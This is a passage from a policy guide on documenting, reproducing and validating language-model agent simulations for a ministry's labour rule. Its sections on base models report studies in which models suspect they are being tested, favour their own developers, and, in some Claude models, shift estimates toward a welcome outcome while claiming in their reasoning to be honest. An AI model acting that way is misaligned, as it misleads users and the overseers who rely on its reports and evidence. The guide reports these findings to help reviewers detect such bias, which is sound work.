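The "if it is wrong" field takes the most work, because someone has to rerun the simulation to fill it in, but it can change how people read a result. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026), Zhong, Su and Witbrock simulated 30 residents of a care home over 200 days and adjusted the services according to explicit rules. One rule increased social events only if a priority score passed 0.75. They stated that this threshold was a modelling choice set in pilot runs. In the main runs the score never reached it, so the level of social events never changed. A reader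 who did not know about the threshold might conclude that residents needed only more home visits, although the simulation never included more social events.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that the official record should link every consequential choice to an identified party, including the choice of scenarios and the account of what the model cannot capture. Otherwise, developers, commissioners and policymakers can each blame the others.

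### The ODD protocol and language models

A register explains individual choices, but a reviewer also needs a description of the whole simulation. Agent-based modellers have a standard format for this called ODD, short for Overview, Design concepts and Details. Ecologists introduced it in 2006 because readers could rarely rebuild a model from a journal article. The 2020 version, which Grimm, Railsback and colleagues set out in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (2020), has seven parts:

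1. Purpose and patterns: the question, and the real-world patterns that the modellers will use to judge the model.
2. Entities, state variables and scales: who and what is in the model, which attributes they have, and how much time and space it covers.
3. Process overview and scheduling: who does what, and in what order.
4. Design concepts: eleven topics, including which results the modellers impose and which arise from the agents' decisions.
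5. Initialization: the state of the model at the start.
6. Input data: outside information that the model reads as it runs.
7. Submodels: the full rules or equations for each process.

The protocol's motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." Grimm and colleagues found that modellers tend to describe the model as they imagine it, which leaves out details that another team would need. They now also encourage modellers to explain the reasons for their design, so an ODD description can overlap with the register. They acknowledge that a description usually takes five to ten pages, and more than thirty for a complex model, so it often ends up in a supplement that few people read. They also note that some modellers think prose is too ambiguous and that only the code is reliable.

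Agent societies cause difficulty in the seventh part, because the rule that decides what a person does is a request to a base model. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) proposes five additional blocks, which cover the agent's memory and decision process, its persona, the settings of every model in use, each request to a model, and the evidence for the results. The fourth block is the most important because it records how the program assembles the text of a request, how it extracts an action from the reply, and what it does if the reply makes no sense. Suppose a simulated manager answers, "I would dismiss two clerks, or possibly three." The program might take the first number, ask again or record no dismissals, and the choice can change the employment figure.

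To find out whether such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters. Players who match earn 100 points each, and players who don't lose 50, so the group settles on one letter over time. The original study asked the base model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. With that instruction, 35% of the runs settled on M, after about 16 rounds on average. When the researchers addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on M, after about 5 rounds. Most people writing a prompt for a simulated clerk would address the model as the clerk, starting with "You are", without thinking of this as an assumption.

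The experiment by Downes and colleagues is limited by its use of a different base model from the original study, and with only 20 runs the 35% could be chance variation around an even split. Changing six other things, including the format of the agents' memory and how the program paired them, made no detectable difference. The stopping rule also needs an entry. Downes and colleagues counted a group as settled when it first passed 95% agreement, but some groups later dropped below that level.

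They also reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none of the papers gave enough information for another team to rebuild the main request to the base model without guessing. Details of how the program built prompts and interpreted replies were incomplete in 77% of cases, and 93% of the papers did not report how often replies failed. Papers that drew policy conclusions scored lower on average than papers explaining a mechanism, though they also tended to describe more complicated systems. The paper on Light Society, the billion-agent platform, left 26 choices open. One person did all the scoring, so the percentages are rough, but a ministry should not expect journal articles to contain what its reviewers need.

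Software can now write the description. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) presents a platform that asks the user about a scenario, drafts an ODD document and builds the simulation from it. According to Downes and colleagues, these documents do not state which base model the simulation uses or how the program assembles prompts and interprets replies. The ministry should therefore ask for the extra blocks even if it receives a neat ODD document.

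### Values in the inputs

A register can be complete and still present a moral judgement as a technical setting. Climate economics provides the best-known example. To compare the cost of cutting emissions now with damage a century away, economists use a discount rate, the percentage by which a dollar counts for less with each year of delay. The present value of damage D after t years at rate r is D / (1 + r)^t. For 100 dollars of damage in 100 years, the results are:

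- At 1.4%: 100 / 1.014^100 = 100 / 4.016 = $24.90
- At 4.3%: 100 / 1.043^100 = 100 / 67.4 = $1.48

A government that uses the lower rate should be willing to spend almost 17 times as much today to prevent the same damage.

Economists usually calculate the discount rate as r = δ + ηg, where δ is how much less people's welfare counts merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η reflects how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1%. He saw no moral reason to value people less because they are born later, and allowed only for a small chance that humanity dies out first. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, this gives a rate of 1.4%. In the 2013 version of his DICE climate model, the American economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 1.45, which gives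 4.3% with growth of about 1.9%.

Nordhaus objected that Stern's rate was far below the returns on real investments. A government that followed it might pass up other investments that would leave future generations better off. In a 2007 review, he put Stern's discounting assumptions into DICE, and the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. He then kept Stern's low δ but raised η until the model matched market returns, and the carbon price fell back to roughly its original level.

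Stern's defenders reply that market returns show how living people save for themselves, and that people born in 2100 cannot take part in today's markets. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 economists with expertise in discounting, and the median recommended rate was 2%, which would value the 100 dollars at $13.80. A survey of opinion can't settle what the living owe to the unborn. A modeller should not choose the discount rate alone, and the register should record that a minister made the choice and why.

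In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, attacked these models more broadly, calling them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He objected to the arbitrary choice of discount rate and to the damage function, the equation that turns a rise in temperature into lost income. In Nordhaus's 2016 version, the percentage loss is 0.236 times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, which gives 2.1% of world income at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. No modern economy has experienced 6°C of warming, and Pindyck argued that neither theory nor data supported the shape of such curves. He added that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which may be the strongest reason to act.

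Defenders answer that the models are useful for comparing policies and showing which assumptions matter, and that the damage estimates can improve. In 2017 Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner combined the published estimates and corrected for duplicates. When they put the result into DICE, the estimated cost of a ton of carbon dioxide rose three- to fourfold. This supports the view that evidence can constrain the damage curve, but it also suggests that the earlier curve had misled people for years. Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about extreme outcomes, which still relies on judgement but makes that judgement easier to see.

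The ministry's own damage function is whatever turns the 55% in entry A-14 into dismissals. Nobody has observed an economy in which AI does most clerical work, so the upper part of that curve is a guess, whether it comes from an equation or from a base model's replies. The ministry's outcome measure, clerical employment, also contains a value judgement. It counts a clerk who keeps the job at two-thirds of the pay as a success, and a clerk who moves to a better job elsewhere as a loss.

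### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see which ones affect the result. Sensitivity auditing, which the statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed in 2013, also examines the people and purposes behind the model. An auditor looks for unstated assumptions and asks whether the modellers have understated their uncertainty to get a usable answer. The auditor also asks whether someone is using mathematics to lend authority to a decision already made, and whether the model addresses the right problem.

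The method grew partly out of the climate dispute. Stern's team had answered its critics with a sensitivity analysis, but in 2010 Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres argued that the analysis failed to defend the result. They thought the uncertainty was too wide for the cost-benefit figures to settle the argument for either side.

In June 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Saltelli and 21 co-authors published a manifesto in *Nature* on making models serve society. They asked modellers to pay attention to assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. By hubris they meant adding detail that makes a model look more accurate without making it so. This warning applies to a contractor who offers ten million agents when ten thousand would be enough to answer the question. On framing, they argued that results partly reflect the interests and training of the people who build the model. On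 unknowns, they wanted experts to admit when they have no answer.

There are good objections to this programme. Most modellers would say they already agree with it, and a list of principles with no one to enforce them may change little. A full audit also takes time, which ministers did not have during the Omicron wave. Opponents of regulation can exploit demands that modellers report more uncertainty, since there is always another assumption to question. A government that sets the model aside because of such doubts falls back on the mental models that Forrester described.

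These objections are weaker in the ministry's case, because a labour rule can usually wait a few months. The ministry can limit the risk of endless delay by fixing the audit's questions and deadline in advance. The questions should include whether the ministry had settled on the rule before it ordered the simulation, which its own staff are least likely to ask.

### When the base model is older than the AI

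The ministry also needs entries that a pandemic modeller would have no reason to include, because an AI system generates the simulated behaviour and AI is also the subject of the forecast.

The base model in the example was trained on text written up to autumn 2026, but the simulation runs to the end of 2029. Its simulated managers and clerks therefore respond to AI based on how people responded to the tools of 2026 and earlier. The prompt can specify that AI now does 55% of clerical work, but the simulated reaction is still an extrapolation. Epidemiologists had a similar difficulty estimating the severity of Omicron.

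No published study appears to measure how far this distorts a simulation of work. The nearest evidence is a side finding in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), which tested how models discuss the news. In at least 23 answers, two of Anthropic's Claude models suspected that they were being tested. These answers concerned stories that broke after the models' training data ended, and in one the model wondered whether it was meant to accept fabricated documents. A simulated manager who doubts what the prompt says about 2029 might react to it less than a real manager would.

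The register should therefore put the end date of the training data next to the capability figures, so that readers can see the three-year gap. The contractor can also run the same simulation with an older base model. If the result changes with the age of the model, the ministry will know that next year's model may change it again.

### When the developer has a stake in the rule

The company that built the base model probably sells the AI systems that the ministry wants to regulate. Researchers have tested whether models favour their makers, but not in simulations.

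Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and asked about the stories in 25 ways. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers then checked whether models were more favourable to their own company, after adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others.

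| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The last three results are indistinguishable from zero. The other four are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the answers concerned regulation. When asked whether an allegation against DeepSeek was a reason to regulate it more, a DeepSeek model said it was not. Finke and Casper could not tell whether companies had trained this tendency in deliberately, caused it by accident, or neither. The newest models from the four companies with a significant effect showed the least of it. They may be either fairer or better at recognising a test.

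*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) tested models on questions in which the company's name should not affect the answer. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google. In another test, the user was considering a job offer and asked only for relevant research papers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making a dull job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, so they warn against using the results to rank companies. The two studies also found different results for OpenAI, which suggests that the size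 of the effect depends on the question.

These models were answering as themselves, whereas an agent in a simulation answers as a clerk or an employer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred the company associated with whichever identity the researchers had assigned them, even when both that identity and the company were fictitious. A persona might therefore weaken the base model's loyalty to its developer, but no published study seems to have tested whether an agent society produces results that favour that developer.

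The ministry can still keep company names out of the prompts, and record whether the developer would be subject to the rule and whether the contractor has commercial ties to the developer. Hiding information from a model is safer than asking it to be fair. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Using base models from several companies also helps against loyalty to one of them, but it would not remove an attitude to AI that all the models share.

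### How training affects what agents say about AI

There is some evidence that models share a favourable attitude to AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that when models included AI in recommendations on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, they usually ranked it first. Models also overestimated the salaries of AI jobs more than those of similar non-AI jobs, and changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%. In the ministry's simulation, such a bias could make clerks too eager to retrain for AI work, and employers too willing to pay for it.

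The way the contractor asks the question can even reverse the attitude. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared models' trust ratings with their choices. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they had to delegate a prediction, they tended to choose the algorithm, even if the human had performed better. Smaller models were more prone to this, and large simulations often use small models to save money. The ministry's rule requires managers to review AI decisions, so a simulated manager who praises human judgement and then approves whatever the AI suggests would make the rule look useless. Real managers may do the same, but the simulation would not be evidence of that, because the base model might have behaved that way whatever the persona.

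Training also affects how much conflict agents will show. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* that models trained to be helpful and harmless may not act out hostile behaviour even where it is realistic. Simulated clerks might accept dismissal politely when real ones would strike. The opinions models express also tend to vary less than people's and to overrepresent those of wealthy, young and liberal people, so clerks close to retirement may be poorly represented.

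Finally, a prompt can reveal which result would be welcome. Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (always landing on the side that helps the cause), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. The Claude models often insisted in their reasoning that the estimate was honest while adjusting it towards the side that helps the cause. If the ministry's prompts describe the rule as a way to protect clerks, some base models may produce results in which it does. The contractor should describe what the rule requires but not its purpose.

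Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these tendencies changes the outcome of a simulated labour market. Until someone does, the register can give only the likely direction of each error, with "no measurement" in the field for its size.

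## Publishing the code and checking that it runs

The ministry's register might list the share of a clerk's work that AI can do as 40%, while the settings file contains 0.45. Only someone with the code can catch that mistake. The contractor's team has already missed it, so publishing the code gives other people a chance to find it.

### The CovidSim dispute

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published Report 9, a paper estimating that Covid-19 could kill about half a million people in Britain if nobody acted to slow it. The country was in lockdown a week later. The estimate came from CovidSim, an agent-based model that uses written rules and places simulated people in households, schools and workplaces across a map. The group had adapted the code, about 15,000 lines, from its models of earlier epidemics and had not released it.

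Neil Ferguson told the Covid-19 Inquiry that Microsoft and the software-hosting company GitHub then helped the group restructure the program (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023). The group released the new version in April 2020 and soon added the scripts and inputs for reproducing Report 9.

Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, listed software engineers' complaints about the code for Communications of the ACM. It had few comments, the original was supposedly one enormous file, and some assumptions existed only inside the program. The most serious complaint was that the same inputs and the same seed could give different results. A newspaper called the code "a buggy mess", and opponents of the lockdown used the criticism against the policy. Wooldridge concluded that the engineering was poor but that the model was "not fundamentally flawed". Imperial College London's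 *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes John Carmack, a well-known video game developer who spent weeks tidying the code, as saying that the bugs were generally in parts of the program that were not in use.

In CODECHECK, a project that Stephen Eglen of Cambridge had co-founded the year before, an outsider runs a study's code and certifies whether it reproduces the published results. Eglen did this for Report 9, using scripts that Ferguson provided. CODECHECK (2020) issued the certificate on 29 May, and news outlets reported it in June.

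Eglen's output was identical to what Ferguson had obtained from the same released code, and most of its differences from the figures printed in Report 9 were under 5%. Imperial College London says these differences arose because the program now gave the same answer every time for a given seed and number of processor threads, the population files were slightly different, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one.

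The certificate therefore showed that an outsider could use the released code to get nearly the same numbers and the same overall findings. The released code was a cleaned-up version of the code behind Report 9, and the certificate did not show that either version was free of errors. The University of Cambridge pointed out that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology, so the certificate was no evidence that half a million deaths was a good estimate. A reader who saw only the headline of Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) could easily have thought that it was.

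Researchers who later tested the original program reproduced Report 9 exactly, but only in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They failed on a Linux machine and did not investigate why, because nobody supported that version any more. The program had produced the published figures, but someone who had tried it only on Linux might have accused the group of making them up. The differences between software versions were too small to change the report's main message. For one strict set of measures, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths and a later release gave 9,500, while plausible changes to the inputs moved the total much further.

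Horner and Symons applied a stricter test in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*. They compared the public archive with an international software development standard, interpreted as it would be for systems whose failure can kill people. They found no public specification, test plan or maintenance manual, and the program barely checked whether its inputs were plausible. The archived files also had later dates than the reports they were supposed to have produced. They could judge only what was public, but they cite studies in which software written without such a process had at least ten times as many errors.

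Wooldridge reports that Ferguson's defence was that more formal engineering would have delayed the report. Ferguson later suggested that locking down one week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives. The risk of delay was a good reason not to start the formal work in March 2020, and it is also a reason to do that work before the next emergency. Wooldridge recommends that governments build and openly test national pandemic models in advance.

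A public, numbered version of a model also helps people check whether a disputed forecast came from it. Critics blamed CovidSim for a forecast of far more deaths in Sweden than occurred. According to Ferguson, a team at Uppsala University had made that forecast with its own program.

### The Climatic Research Unit emails

Climate scientists had been through a similar dispute a decade earlier. In November 2009, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia and published more than 1,000 emails from its Climatic Research Unit. The unit and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, maintained one of the main records of global temperature. Critics had spent years asking for the weather station data and code behind the record. The unit had refused most of their requests, partly because some national weather services had supplied their data in confidence.

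The emails revealed other reasons. In 2005 the unit's director, Phil Jones, had asked a critic why he should share data with someone who wanted to find something wrong with it. In 2008, after someone requested correspondence about an international climate report, he asked a colleague to delete emails about the report. The unit was also under pressure, receiving about 60 information requests within days in July 2009.

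Several inquiries in 2010 cleared the scientists at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit of dishonesty. The most thorough, chaired by the former civil servant Muir Russell, did not doubt their rigour but criticised "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". To test the charge that the unit had manipulated the temperature record, Russell's team downloaded station data from public sources and wrote its own program. This took less than two days and produced a similar warming trend. The Information Commissioner's Office concluded that the university had mishandled information requests, but by then it was too late to prosecute anyone.

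Climate researchers then began to publish more of their data and code. The Met Office released data from more than 1,500 stations in December 2009, and published its code. In 2011 the UK Information Commissioner ordered the University of East Anglia to give an Oxford physicist data it had withheld, and the university then published nearly all its station data. That year Berkeley Earth, a group founded by a physicist who doubted the existing records, compiled its own temperature record and found almost the same warming.

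The Climatic Research Unit had little to hide, but its secrecy made it look as if it did. Muir Russell's team could check the unit's result in two days only because the calculation was simple and the raw data were available elsewhere. Outsiders can't check an agent-society simulation this way, because without the prompts and the replies they can only build a different simulation.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

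In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent. It also released a program that estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI system that can do the best engineers' coding work much faster and more cheaply. The program has about 300 lines. It repeatedly draws values for its uncertain inputs and calculates an arrival date for each draw, but it does not simulate a society of agents.

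In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The AI 2027 program extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the last, and the forecasters attached no uncertainty to the 10%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the task length becomes infinite in under four years whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had lowered the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median arrival date was still 2035.

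The program also failed to match its description. The forecasters wrote that they had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the code contains no such calculation. They had typed in their own dates. Members of the team had also shared a graph as the forecast, but the program had not produced it.

Running the model backwards exposed a bug, because the model implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without AI. The AI Futures Project explained the cause in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The program was supposed to raise the speed-up from AI gradually from 1.1 to 8.5, but it applied the formula to the whole multiplier instead of the part above 1. As a result, research halfway through a simulation was 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.87 times.

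Fixing that bug moved the median date nine months later. All the corrections, from titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The team paid each critic $500. It rejected most of titotal's other objections and said it should have given the accelerating trend more weight. In response to the nanosecond experiment, it said anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings become easier as AI improves.

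Before titotal's critique appeared, hundreds of people had reviewed the text of AI 2027 and almost a million had visited the website. Finding these faults required access to the code, but access was not enough. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had also run the program, and had switched off the accelerating trend because it looked suspicious, but had missed many of the problems that titotal found.

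The team has since replaced the program with the AI Futures Model, which anyone can adjust on a public website. Its dates have been getting earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved the median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways of estimating that date and listed the changes to the model.

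By November the successor model looked wrong too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had published estimates implying that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. They now expect an AI system to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, and they reached no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong.

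The version with the bug may therefore be closer to the truth than the corrected one. Fixing the bug was still right, because a program that gets a good answer through unintended arithmetic will not do so reliably. But finding bugs is verification, and the ministry will still need to validate the forecast.

### Three levels of reproduction

People use "reproducible" to mean quite different things. *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012* (Eglen, 2020) counts the key findings of another Imperial report as reproducible, although the rerun gave different absolute values and only "qualitatively similar" results. A certificate for the ministry should state what level of reproducibility the outsider achieved.

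| Level | What the outsider does | What counts as success | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Runs the same code on the same inputs in the same environment | Every number matches | Eglen's output files matched Ferguson's |
| Statistical | Runs the same code with new seeds | The difference is no larger than chance would produce | CovidSim's ten-run averages came close to Report 9, though without a formal test |
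| Conclusion | Rebuilds the simulation, or changes part of it | The main finding survives | Russell's team produced its own temperature trend |

Checking that the code reproduces the reported numbers exactly catches a wrong file, a hidden manual step or an invented figure, but not a bug, because the bug will produce the same number again.

For the statistical level, the ministry has to decide in advance how much difference it will accept. Suppose the contractor reports that the rule saves 2 percentage points of clerical employment, averaged over 30 seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between seeds. If an outsider runs 30 new seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.6 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 0.15, so about 95% of reruns should give an average between 1.7 and 2.3. A result of 1.4 would suggest that the base model, the code or the inputs had changed.

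Reproducing the conclusion is the most informative level of checking because it does not depend on the contractor's code, but a failure is harder to interpret. If a rebuilt simulation shows no effect, either team could have made the mistake.

A base model makes exact reproduction difficult even when nothing changes. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request 1,000 times to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), with the random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different replies. The main cause was that the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size slightly alters how the arithmetic is rounded. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 replies were identical, though the model ran more slowly. CovidSim had a similar problem with processor threads.

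### What the ministry should archive

Imperial's later work is a good precedent. For SirCovid, a simpler model that the group used for regular advice to government, a program called orderly stored every run together with the code, data and parameters that produced it. An agent society needs a few more steps:

1. Before the main runs, the contractor freezes the code, prompts and personas under a version number, and prints that number beside every figure it reports.
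2. The program logs every request and every reply in full, including replies that made no sense, with the seed, the settings, the date and the exact version of the base model.
3. The contractor runs the headline comparison on an open-weight model as well, and stores a copy of that model with the software needed to run it.
4. An outsider reruns the headline figure before the minister sees it, and records which level of reproduction was possible.

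The third step prepares for losing the commercial model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave researchers three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a model that about a hundred papers had used. It restored access after they protested, but a ministry cannot count on that. The contractor should run the open-weight model while it can still compare the answers with the commercial model's. If they differ widely, the open-weight model will be a poor substitute later.

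Once a commercial model is no longer available, the outsider can still replay the logs by running the program with the stored replies instead of querying the base model. This lets the outsider check everything the contractor's code did with the replies, from turning them into dismissals to calculating the final percentage, but not whether the model would give the same replies again. Replay also fails as soon as someone changes the simulation. If a reviewer raises the cost of dismissing a clerk, the firms face a different situation in the second month, so the program writes different prompts, and the log has no replies to match them.

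The logs fit on a cheap portable drive. If 10,000 workers and 500 firms each act once a month for 24 months, one run makes 252,000 requests. Thirty seeds with the rule and thirty without it make about 15 million. At six kilobytes for each request and its reply, the logs take up roughly 90 gigabytes.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Privacy is the strongest objection to publishing everything. The ministry's personas come from a labour force survey, and a detailed description of a 58-year-old payroll clerk in a small town may identify a real person. The contractor can publish the code that builds the personas, along with invented personas in the same format, so that anyone can run the program. The outsider can then check the real figure inside a secure facility like those that statistical offices already use for survey records. The ministry should give a reason for each file it withholds.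 The Climatic Research Unit had promised to keep some of its data confidential, but it was also slow to identify the stations it had used, which was much harder to justify.

The cost of the check depends mainly on how well the contractor prepared. *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020) describes the rerun of a different Imperial study as straightforward. It took several hours of computing, and the researchers had supplied all the code in a package that recreated their software environment. Rerunning the ministry's 15 million requests would cost far more, but the outsider could use five seeds instead of 30. The standard error would then rise from 0.15 to 0.29, but the check could still distinguish an effect of 2 points from an effect of 1. Replaying the logs costs almost nothing.

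Openness also takes up staff time, because some readers will search the code for anything embarrassing. The ministry should expect this when a rule is controversial. Publishing the material on the same day as the result at least avoids the situation of the Climatic Research Unit, which faced dozens of demands for data after relations with its critics had broken down.

Trade secrecy is harder to settle. A commercial developer will not hand over its base model, so the ministry can ask only for the logs and the open-weight comparison. The contractor may also regard its prompts and its method for building personas as the product it sells. As a compromise, an outsider could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, and an independent body could hold a copy in case the contractor closes or someone challenges the result in court.

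A confidential inspection by a few chosen people is better than no check, but it is a weaker safeguard than publication. Volunteers corrected the AI 2027 model after it became public and they grew curious about it. If the contractor refuses even a confidential inspection, the ministry should treat the simulation as exploratory.

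## Testing the simulation against real people and events

An outsider could reproduce every number in the contractor's report even if the simulated clerks behaved unlike any real clerk, so the ministry also has to validate the simulation against real people and events.

Five comparisons are available. The table lists them from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | The ministry's version | What passing supports |
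|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Agents modelled on 400 real clerks fill in a questionnaire, and so do the clerks | Trying out questions and looking for reactions that nobody had thought of |
| Group averages | The share of simulated clerks who would retrain, against the share in a survey | Rough estimates for similar questions and similar groups |
| Treatment effects | Real and simulated managers each read one of two versions of the rule, chosen at random | Choosing which version to try in real firms |
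| Interaction | Groups of real managers and clerks play a hiring game, and so do groups of agents | Explanations of how individual choices add up |
| Events after the base model's training data ends | Forecasts of clerical employment, against later official statistics | Forecasts of the same quantity over a similar period |

A simulation can pass a harder test and fail an easier one, because mistakes about individual clerks may cancel out in the average. The ministry therefore has to choose tests that match its claim. Its claim that the rule saves 2 percentage points of clerical employment depends on treatment effects and on interaction, so a good match with a survey would not be enough to support it.

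Many published simulations skip all five. In 2025 Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed research on agent societies and found that many studies relied only on someone's judgement that the output was believable. Even the most careful studies offered weak evidence that their simulations matched the real system. Li and Tao add that researchers often present a few selected transcripts, which hides any variation between runs.

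Believability is a poor test because base models are so good at seeming human. Taillandier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people talking to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, took it for the human 73% of the time. Fidelity to a persona is also a poor test, because it measures how well an agent follows its prompt, and the persona may resemble no real person. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that agents kept to their assigned traits 91.5% of the time in 400 controlled experiments on MatrAIx, the platform with 8.3 billion persona records.

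### Single answers

In the best-known test of individual answers, from 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a base model to create digital twins, which are agents each modelled on one real person. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

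The twins matched their humans' answers on about 69% of questions, and the humans matched their own earlier answers on about 81%. The headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second, though many readers take it as the share of questions the twins got right. It is still a good result, because nobody can expect a twin to predict a person better than the person does. Agents that knew only a person's demographic details scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interviews helped.

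Later studies have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 studies, with the analysis fixed in advance, that compared people with digital twins built from their earlier answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between twin and human averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins were stereotyped, too similar to one another and more rational than the people they copied. Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (September 2026) reported much the same conclusion from a new study.

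The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose 80% of clerks say they would accept retraining. An agent that always says yes will be right 80% of the time but give no information about which clerks would refuse. An agent can score well on accuracy by matching the majority view, but correlation measures whether it captures how people differ. A ministry that wants to know which clerks would leave their jobs needs to predict these differences, and the evidence that agents can do so is weak.

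### Group averages

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith 2026), published in September 2026 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compares digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, and did especially badly for Republicans and Black adults. Ministries usually need estimates for populations rather than particular people, so twins that predict individuals poorly might still have been useful if their combined answers had matched the polls.

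The twins' errors were systematic. In Smith's companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Both errors could distort a labour-market simulation. Simulated older clerks might all refuse to retrain while younger ones all agreed, and a subsidy might appear to attract nearly everyone eligible. The 93% to 97% take-up in the Chinese wage study may be an example.

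Verasight, a survey company, has published several quantitative tests of synthetic sampling. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the first, in which different base models missed the real figures for Donald Trump's approval and voting intentions by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error for large demographic groups was about 8 points. The models also almost never answered "don't know".

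*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, later tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 on voting intentions, but it missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A rule on human review of staffing decisions is a new and obscure subject, so the larger error is the better guide for the ministry.

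Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. If random sampling had caused the error, ten times as many agents would have cut it by about two-thirds. Almost all of it must have come from the base model and the way the researchers used it, and adding agents does not correct such an error. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help either.

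Verasight sells surveys of real people and Pew conducts them, so both have an interest in how well simulated respondents perform. But Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) also found error rates that they considered too high for practical use, and too little improvement between models to expect newer ones to solve the problem. The models predicted people's views mainly from their party and did much worse for people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This undermines one of the main selling points of simulated respondents, access to groups that pollsters find hard to reach.

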